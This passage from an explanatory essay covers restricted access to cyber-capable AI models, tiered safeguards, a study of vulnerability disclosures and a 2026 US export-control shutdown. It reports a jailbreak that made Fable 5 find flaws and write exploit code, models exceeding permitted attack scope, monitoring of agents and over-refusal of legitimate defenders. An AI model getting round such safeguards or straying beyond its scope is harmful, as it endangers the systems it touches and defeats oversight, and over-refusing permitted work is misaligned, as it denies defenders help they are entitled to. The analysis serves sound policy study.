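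Customers can get some of the benefit without joining. Under a partner programme, security firms such as Accenture and Cisco use the models on their clients' behalf. The insurance firm in Vienna could hire one to look for flaws in its claims system and would receive the findings and proposed repairs, but not the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that access stays with the partner. A client could lie about owning a system, so the partner has to check which systems it is allowed to test. Customers can also reach Daybreak through Amazon's cloud, but OpenAI itself must still approve them, which avoids some of the problems with resellers.

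### Anthropic's chosen partners

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it generally. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that built or maintained critical software, and let them scan their own code and open-source projects.

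Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for use after the credits ran out. Without the credits, the price might have deterred many organisations, especially non-profits that maintain free software. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on each one's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

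The criterion is sensible, but outsiders couldn't check how well Anthropic applied it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new participants. Secrecy may protect them, since a list of users would tell attackers whose accounts to steal. But it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether large customers or Anthropic's business partners got preference over equally important organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relaying reporting by TechCrunch and the Financial Times, said the organisations came from countries friendly to the United States, such as Germany, Japan and India.

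A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with key safeguards removed, through Glasswing, as Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* described. (The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both.)

The release is surprising because only a week earlier Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model with Mythos-level cyber abilities to the public. It added that safeguards also needed to be precise. Anthropic evidently sacrificed precision in Fable 5's safeguards. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, acknowledged that it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be sent to another model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

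### From partners to applicants

Organisations could also apply to join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which at first covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand the program. Claude Enterprise customers could already use Mythos 5 indirectly through Claude Security, which scanned their code with the model, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. A scanning product gives an attacker who signs up less freedom than direct access to the model would.

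On 6 October, Anthropic relaunched the programme with three levels and let security teams apply for the one that suited their work. Each level included the same models, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the levels differ in what the models will do for the user. Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

Safety is a better explanation for Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.2 than a shortage of computing capacity or a wish to charge more. When the model came out in November, it cost 68% less per token than Mythos Preview had in April, but customers still had to pass vetting to use it. If capacity or revenue had been the main reason, the restriction would probably have eased as the price fell.

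**Biology.** Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program when it released Mythos 5.1 in September, according to *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* by Liu, a developer who applied to the cyber programme. Fable's safeguards block some biology questions that a medical researcher might need to ask. Organisations doing useful biomedical research can apply to use Mythos instead, Anthropic said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

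Biology has the same dual-use problem. Someone asking how a virus evades immunity might be designing a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. But an attacker who got through vetting could do harm on a larger scale than in cybersecurity, and there is no equivalent of a software update to limit the damage a few days later. A provider might therefore reasonably prefer the strict vetting in the last row of the invented example's table. Vetting may also be easier in biology, because people usually work with dangerous pathogens in laboratories that must follow biosafety rules, whereas a good security researcher may work alone at home. A provider could ask for evidence of the laboratory's approvals, but it would still have to worry about an employee with bad intentions.

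### How one model serves several levels

A provider can change the safeguards for each access level at several points as a request passes through its system, so it doesn't need to build a new model for each level.

Before a request reaches the model, a classifier may estimate how dangerous it is. Suppose the classifier gives a request for attack code a score of 0.7 out of 1. The provider could block requests above 0.5 for ordinary customers but only above 0.9 for vetted ones, so a vetted defender's request would go through. Or it could switch the classifier off for vetted customers, as OpenAI described in August when it introduced Blue. Adjusting the classifier takes little work and is quick to reverse, but it can't help when the model itself refuses.

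To change the model's own refusals, the provider has to train it differently. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to accept certain high-risk requests that Sol refuses. A single model can also learn to apply more than one standard. For example, Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A provider could in principle use the same technique to relax a model's refusals for vetted users, but someone might find a way to trigger the relaxed behaviour without being vetted. A separate model avoids this risk because ordinary accounts cannot access it.

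A provider can pass a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Fable 5.1 declines some requests about cybersecurity or biology and hands others to an Opus model, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's classifiers had limited the bird flu researcher's use of Claude in this way. OpenAI also reroutes some requests to a fallback model and may show the user a message about it. An honest user at least gets an answer, and an attacker gets less help than the strongest model could give. But a defender may need the strongest model to find a security flaw that the weaker one can't.

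Monitoring operates after the model has begun to work. It can catch patterns that no single request reveals. It can also catch a model exceeding its instructions while working for an honest user, which vetting the user doesn't prevent. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber avoided attacking services outside the permitted scope 94.49% of the time, and GPT-6 Cyber did so 99.93% of the time. OpenAI still advises Daybreak users to run the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and encourages them to use an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before the model carries them out.

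Monitoring can conflict with confidentiality. A security firm's requests may describe flaws that its client hasn't yet repaired, so the firm has good reason to want OpenAI to store nothing. But a provider that stores nothing will struggle to notice a pattern that develops over weeks. Joining Daybreak doesn't change a customer's data-retention terms, so customers who already have Zero Data Retention can keep it. To use GPT-6 Cyber with Zero Data Retention, they must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, presumably so that OpenAI can still check for misuse. Their requests must also come from an internet address on an approved list, which makes a stolen API key much less useful. CyberScoop reported that customers can opt out of having their Daybreak work used for training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

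### Many users or a chosen few?

OpenAI argued from the start for verifying as many defenders as possible. In spring it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI also expected other companies to offer models with similar abilities soon, some with open weights. If attackers will get such models anyway, defenders without access lose time to prepare.

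Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. It wanted to use that time to repair the software that the most people depend on, and thought releasing Mythos widely would give attackers its abilities before the repairs were done. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

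The invented example is too favourable to OpenAI's approach if it counts every defender equally. An engineer who repairs the Linux kernel protects far more people than a consultant who tests one shop's website. A programme for 50 organisations can do a lot of good if it picks the right ones. But Anthropic can only choose from the organisations it knows about, so it may miss the one unpaid maintainer of a small library that thousands of programs use.

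Choosing customers also gives a company power over a market. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. A security firm with access can find flaws that a rival without it can't, and can advertise that advantage. Verification with published conditions is fairer because anyone can see what to provide. However, OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its checks or let its support staff overrule a decision.

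The approaches have since grown more alike. Anthropic came to think that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools, and it now takes applications. OpenAI chose the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber itself, despite its objections to picking winners. This seems a reasonable compromise, because broad verification suits tasks where a few dishonest users would gain little, while a small group suits a new model whose dangers the company doesn't yet understand. The group should grow as the company learns more, or its first members will have a permanent advantage.

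### Mistakes in both directions

Vetted programmes have not ended complaints about wrongly blocked requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Researchers had also complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests, although OpenAI had designed it to refuse less, and OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

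By November, some researchers were complaining to TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint has some merit, because Blue may still refuse legitimate requests for attack code that those models would accept. How serious this is depends on how far open models lag behind, since a defender may do better with a restricted Astra than an attacker with a much weaker model. Blue users can apply for Red, but they have to pass a separate review.

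An approved customer can still encounter the ordinary safeguards if a request comes from the wrong API project or leaves out the Daybreak setting. OpenAI also warns that approval doesn't remove every safeguard, so a user whose request is refused may need to check whether the account, the classifier or the model caused the refusal.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 wrongly blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how common these blocks were to begin with. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 that month.

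OpenAI has also had to correct a technical problem in its verification process. It then removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individual accounts, called this its own error and apologised. It asked those users to apply again but didn't promise to readmit them. OpenAI didn't specify in its notice how many accounts were involved or whether the problem had let in people who should have failed the check. The removal suggests that OpenAI no longer trusted the original approvals. Any legitimate researchers among those users lost their reduced safeguards until OpenAI could review them again.

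## What has restricted release achieved?

Project Glasswing offers the best evidence so far, because software companies publish many of the flaws they repair. The firms that got Claude Mythos Preview early later disclosed far more flaws in their products, and attackers don't seem to have exploited the extra ones. Nobody has measured whether withholding the model from everyone else prevented any attacks. Any protection was also temporary, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by only about four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Glasswing firms had typically needed more than three months to repair a flaw reported from outside.

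### Comparing firms with and without Mythos

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the launch using public records. When a flaw becomes public, it usually gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international register. Each entry gives the date, the affected products and sometimes the finder. Mosk took all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. To see which flaws attackers had used, he checked two catalogues of known attacks, one kept by a US government agency and one by a security firm.

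The 13 firms with access were IBM, which joined in May, and the 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei and the router maker Tenda, because Anthropic's ownership rules denied those firms access for the whole period. Adding nine Russian firms made no difference, since they had only ten published flaws in total. A second comparison used 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel and five banks. It ends in May because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June.

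Mosk's method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. A before-and-after comparison of the partners alone would include the effects of everything else that happened that spring, and a comparison of the two groups only after April would be skewed by Microsoft's size. If a firm with access goes from 20 disclosures a month to 60, while a firm without it goes from five to six, the first firm's disclosures triple and the second's grow by a fifth. The estimated effect of access is then a 2.5-fold increase in disclosures (3 ÷ 1.2).

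To combine all the firms, Mosk fitted this equation to monthly data from October 2025 to September 2026:

log(1 + N) = firm level + month level + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. The firm level captures lasting differences such as size, and the month level captures anything that affected all firms at once. Access is 1 for a firm that has Mythos and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of having it. The logarithm expresses this effect in terms of proportional growth, and adding 1 allows the calculation to include months when no flaws became public. The method assumes that, without Glasswing, disclosures would have grown at the same rate for firms with and without access.

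### More disclosures, but no clear change in attacks

Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2 (e^0.784). The partners had averaged 29 disclosures a month before the launch, so this amounts to about 36 more per firm. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 13 firms. A test designed for small groups gives a 95% confidence interval of about a 40% to 240% increase.

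The number of flaws that could do more damage than the median flaw rose about two and a half times. The model found memory errors, which are easy for AI to confirm because they make a program crash, but it also found flaws such as missing permission checks, which rose about as much. Finding those requires an understanding of what the software is supposed to do. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms weren't publishing a backlog of old reports.

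The table shows the effect on disclosures and what attackers did. The percentages in the last three rows are shares of the partners' published flaws.

| Outcome | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | Up about 120% | Up about 40% (April and May only) |
| Exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, possibly by chance |
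| Exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, possibly by chance | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Already under attack when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

These falls overstate the benefit, because the share of flaws exploited drops when disclosures rise, even if attacks don't decrease. Before the launch, the partners disclosed a combined total of about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If disclosures rise by two thirds, to about 630, and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.0% even though no attacks were prevented. This is roughly what happened. Mosk found no clear change in the number of exploited flaws, although there were too few to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Because there were so few partners, he considers even the drop in the share "suggestive rather than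 established".

The result is still mildly encouraging, because every disclosure reveals a flaw to attackers and a large rise in disclosures could have brought a large rise in attacks. If Mythos helps vendors find flaws before attackers do, attacks on undisclosed flaws should eventually decline too. Mosk did not see that decline, but six months may have been too short, because attackers had largely developed those attacks before the launch.

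### What happened to outside researchers

Many large software companies pay outside researchers to report flaws. These researchers couldn't use Mythos but now had to compete with security teams that could. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had been credited with reporting at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop working.

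The 57% reflects a small change per person, since researchers who had worked mostly on the partners' code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Their reports may also have been declining slightly before the launch. Still, the move to other code gave firms without Mythos more help from people who had previously worked for the partners' bounties, a benefit of Glasswing that its critics could easily miss.

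Outsiders remained interested in the partners' products. Their reports to the partners tripled, from about 18 to 54 per firm per month, mostly because of people who had no credited finding in 2024. The partners' own teams increased their credited finds from about 4 to 32 a month, which accounted for only about a third of the total rise.

### How much of the rise was due to Mythos?

Outside reports tripled even though the newcomers did not have Mythos, which is a reason to doubt that the model caused the whole increase. The newcomers may have used improved public models, or the publicity around Mythos may have drawn them to the work. The internal finds are better evidence of the model's effect, and Mosk probably undercounts them because many records don't name the finder.

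Besides Mythos, Chinese firms also could not use OpenAI's models or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump among the partners from February, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from about 120% to 63%. This correction may be too large, because it attributes March's rise to Opus 4.6 even though the partners were already using Mythos that month. But it also does not separately account for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April.

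The 26 large firms elsewhere are in some ways a better comparison because they could use the public American models. Compared with them, the increase was only about 40%. Part of the gap is probably due to timing, since that comparison covers only April and May, when the partners' lead over the Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. An effect between 40% and 120% seems more believable than either figure.

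Anthropic chose the partners because their software was important, and such firms might have adopted AI tools quickly anyway. Mosk tested this by analyzing the data as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. When Mosk accounted for the partners' own long-term growth trend, disclosures were still about twice as high as expected. These checks make it unlikely that a gradual difference between the groups explains the result, but they can't rule out something else that happened to the same firms that spring.

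Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has restricted what researchers may publish before a fix is available. A permanent difference in rules does not distort the comparison, but a stricter policy introduced around April would have made the partners look better. Mosk found no sign of one. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws per month, up from 46, and the share published by independent bodies barely changed. He can't see flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

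The researchers' move to other code may have biased the estimate in the opposite direction, making the model's effect look smaller. If some of them began finding flaws in Chinese products because the partners had Mythos, they raised the comparison group's total. Mosk's figures suggest this happened, but they are based on very few researchers.

### Giving access and denying it

Mosk's study estimates the effect of giving Mythos to defenders, but not the effect of withholding it from everyone else. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, the 13 firms would have had it too and might have found just as many flaws. Measuring the benefit of keeping it from attackers would require knowing how many attacks would have followed a general release.

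Comparing partners with other firms can't show what restricted release has achieved, because attackers had no authorised access to Mythos whichever firm they attacked. The number of exploited flaws has stayed steady, as we would expect either if the restriction had prevented a wave of attacks or if attackers would have been slow to use the model anyway.

The launch of GPT-5.5 is a rough test of what restricted release achieves. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked it among the strongest models it had tested, and that it was the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that some people have argued that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch nevertheless caused no catastrophe.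 But Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, and the public version of GPT-5.5 restricted high-risk requests. Its launch is therefore better evidence for releasing a strong model with safeguards than for releasing one without them.

Withholding a model also has a drawback, which Mosk can't measure either. The insurance firm in Vienna benefits from Glasswing if it uses Microsoft's or Cisco's products, even though it never uses Mythos itself. If its office router comes from TP-Link, which Mosk counts as Chinese, TP-Link could not use Mythos to check it. The firm's safety then depends on other tools and on outside researchers choosing to examine the router.

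### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Other counts also show a sharp rise in disclosures in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organisations in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos. Epoch AI's first count, *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), put June's total at more than 3.5 times the old record. Later changes to the 2025 data reduced this to just over three times.

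Epoch's count has no comparison group, so it shows a change in the industry but not how much Glasswing contributed. Epoch suggests that greater interest in finding flaws may also have played a part. The count includes Oracle, which was not a launch partner. In Mosk's data, Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 per month before the launch to 719 per month from June to September, more than either Microsoft's or Google's. Oracle may have joined when Glasswing expanded, as Anthropic didn't name the new members, or it may have used other models.

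Anthropic's own figures are much larger. It reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that at the April launch, 99% of the flaws found had not yet been addressed and Anthropic had not reported how many it had validated. Outsiders can't check unpublished flaws, and Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful. But even if only half of the flaws are real, they will take a great deal of work to repair.

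Mosk's estimate of 36 more disclosures a month per firm implies about 470 more a month for all 13. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months. The partners' combined total rose by more, about 1,100 a month, because disclosures by Microsoft and Google grew much faster than the typical partner's. Even at that rate, publishing the flaws would take about nine months, and the model can keep finding more in the meantime. The comparison is rough, since some of the flaws were in other organisations' software.

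In May 2026, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argued that the scarce resource was now the work that follows discovery. Models make it cheap to produce suspected flaws, but people still have to check them, prepare repairs, review the changes and release an update. They calculate the cost of each repair that a software maintainer accepts as:

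(G + V + R + T) ÷ number of genuine flaws

G is the cost of generating suspected flaws, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing repairs, and T the cost of reviewing and releasing them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws at $10 each, and an expert who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one. If 200 are genuine and each takes ten more hours of the expert's time, the total is $310,000, or $1,550 per repair. Making the model free would save only $50 per repair. A better model that produced 400 genuine flaws would lower the cost to $1,275 per repair, but it would double the repair work from 2,000 hours to 4,000.

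Mosk did not find that repairs slowed, but his two measures cannot rule out the backlog that Pesoli and colleagues expect, because they cover only flaws that someone has repaired and disclosed. The partners did not become slower at repairing flaws received from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on researchers' findings, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software for users and did not have Mythos, still issued repairs for the partners' flaws in a median of one day. Mosk accepts that repair capacity may be limiting what the partners disclose.

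How well an organisation handles bug reports probably depends on the systems it already has. Mozilla reported that Mythos had identified 271 bugs for version 150 of its Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April. It already had systems for testing code, removing duplicate reports and checking repairs. An unpaid maintainer may have only evenings and weekends for this work. Pesoli and colleagues warn that such projects can now receive reports as fast as machines produce them, while the time to review them stays the same.

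This makes Anthropic's spending look unbalanced, because the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits but $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for a model to draft repairs as well as find flaws, but someone who knows the software still has to decide whether a repair is safe to release. More money for maintainers might have done more good than more searching for flaws.

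A published fix protects only those who install it, and Mosk did not observe installation. Until users install it, publishing the fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. Using $1,000 of computing, the model identified the underlying flaws and built an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords when a web page loaded. The model compromised six recent Firefox releases this way. If Glasswing doubles the number of fixes but users wait just as long to get them, attackers have twice as many to study.

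Signs of strain appeared after the period that Mosk's main estimates cover. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical disclosures in October, including one involving GitLab, a software development platform. The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to such emergencies were overstretched. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, since more people were trying to repair the internet's software. It is too early to say whether he is right.

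### How long can a head start last?

Attackers no longer need to get past a company's vetting once they can download an equally capable model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

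Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put open models about 5.7 months behind on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI found that the lag across all kinds of abilities has averaged four months since January. In a newer cyber estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from August, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, which is at the long end of AISI's range.

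An equally capable open model arriving four to seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April would appear between early August and early November 2026. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when it was announced, so their head start was slightly longer. That is not much time for repairs, since before the launch the partners typically took about 110 days to repair a flaw reported by the Zero Day Initiative. At that pace, a flaw reported on launch day would be repaired about two weeks before the open model arrived with a four-month head start, or about three and a half months before with a seven-month one. Many flaws that the partners first found in July would still have been unrepaired in early October.

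This calculation assumes that open models catch up with a large advance as quickly as they did with smaller ones. AISI warns that its figures don't predict this, and later results suggest that August was too early. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's new Kimi K3 with the best closed models. (CAISI is AISI's US counterpart.) Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. When tested on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. If GLM-5.3 was at the level the frontier had reached in January or February, it did not close the gap in August either.

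The estimate also assumes that attackers have no other route to a strong model. They may jailbreak a public one or steal a vetted account, and either could end the head start early. But the restriction itself may lengthen the lag, because a rival can't easily train on the answers of a model it can't reach. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

Attackers may not need a model as good as Mythos, though. GLM-5.3 was months behind the closed frontier and could still turn Mozilla's fixes into attacks. So a head start calculated from the best models' scores will overstate the protection against simpler attacks, such as exploiting a flaw someone else has already found. Price won't deter attackers much either. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched.

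Open-weight models also reach defenders whom the restricted programmes leave out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When an open model matches Mythos Preview, excluded firms and independent researchers will be able to use it to search their own code, but attackers will get it on the same day.

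## Should companies or governments choose the customers?

Until June 2026, AI companies decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. That month, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off two models for every customer, and OpenAI limited a third model to about 20 organisations with the government's approval. The government acted quickly, but on a doubtful legal basis and, judging by the public evidence, over a minor flaw. These problems don't mean companies should decide alone, and even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, provided it follows a clear and public process.

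### From executive order to shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining powerful models before release. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. A week after the signing, Anthropic released Fable 5 to ordinary customers and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted ones.

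At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, barring it from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

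Daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved organisations without a licence, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol more widely in July, after CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had evaluated it (Quartz, 2026).

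| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Ordinary customers | Vetted partners | Not released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| July | Ordinary customers | Vetted partners | Approved customers, then general availability |

### What the executive order left voluntary

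Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for this decision, give officials access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the first trusted partners. The order rules out using this part of it to create compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

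The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the government's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners. If officials took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, ordinary customers would get it 44 days after the government did. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

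A developer can legally decline all of this. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form". But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's path (S&P Global, 2026). After what happened to Anthropic, few companies would have treated the government's invitation as entirely optional.

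OpenAI had already accepted more than the executive order asked for. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told officials who was in it. News reports describe a stronger government role. The Associated Press reported that the Trump administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, in an article the Los Angeles Times ran as *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved them one by one. If so, the government had a veto over individual customers, whereas the order only describes the government and companies choosing partners together.

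### When is using a model an export?

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that it was also the department's first use of the act's power over emerging technologies.

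Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law extends that far. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence and applies to users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That rule seems unlikely to cover a claims handler in Vienna. Lutnick also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which is broader but still requires an export.

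American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in California who gives a Chinese colleague a restricted chip design may have made one. But a Fable customer receives only the model's answers, not its weights, design or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

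The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, even though people can work out the source code from them with a lot of effort. The scale of the distillation campaigns against Claude makes the government's reply somewhat stronger than this comparison suggests. But those campaigns relied on false accounts, and people who lie about who they are would probably lie about their nationality too.

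### Why Americans lost access as well

The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. But it took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

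Anthropic's existing checks would not have been enough to establish citizenship. An IP address or a payment card only suggests where someone lives. An Austrian engineer in Texas on a temporary work visa would look American, and Americans working abroad would look foreign. A passport would show citizenship, but Anthropic had asked only a small group of users for identity documents. Business customers were even harder to check, because many people may use the model through one company's account.

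Even a very accurate check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. Suppose 100 million of its users were foreign nationals and the check identified 99.9% of them. It would still let 100,000 through, and each one could put the company in breach of an order backed by criminal penalties. Shutting the models down for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. If providers build such checks to comply with a rule aimed at foreigners, Americans will also have to prove their nationality.

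### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration accused Anthropic of not responding seriously when Amazon raised the problem. 9to5Mac relayed an earlier Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release. But a person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Different parts of the government may have given Anthropic different answers.

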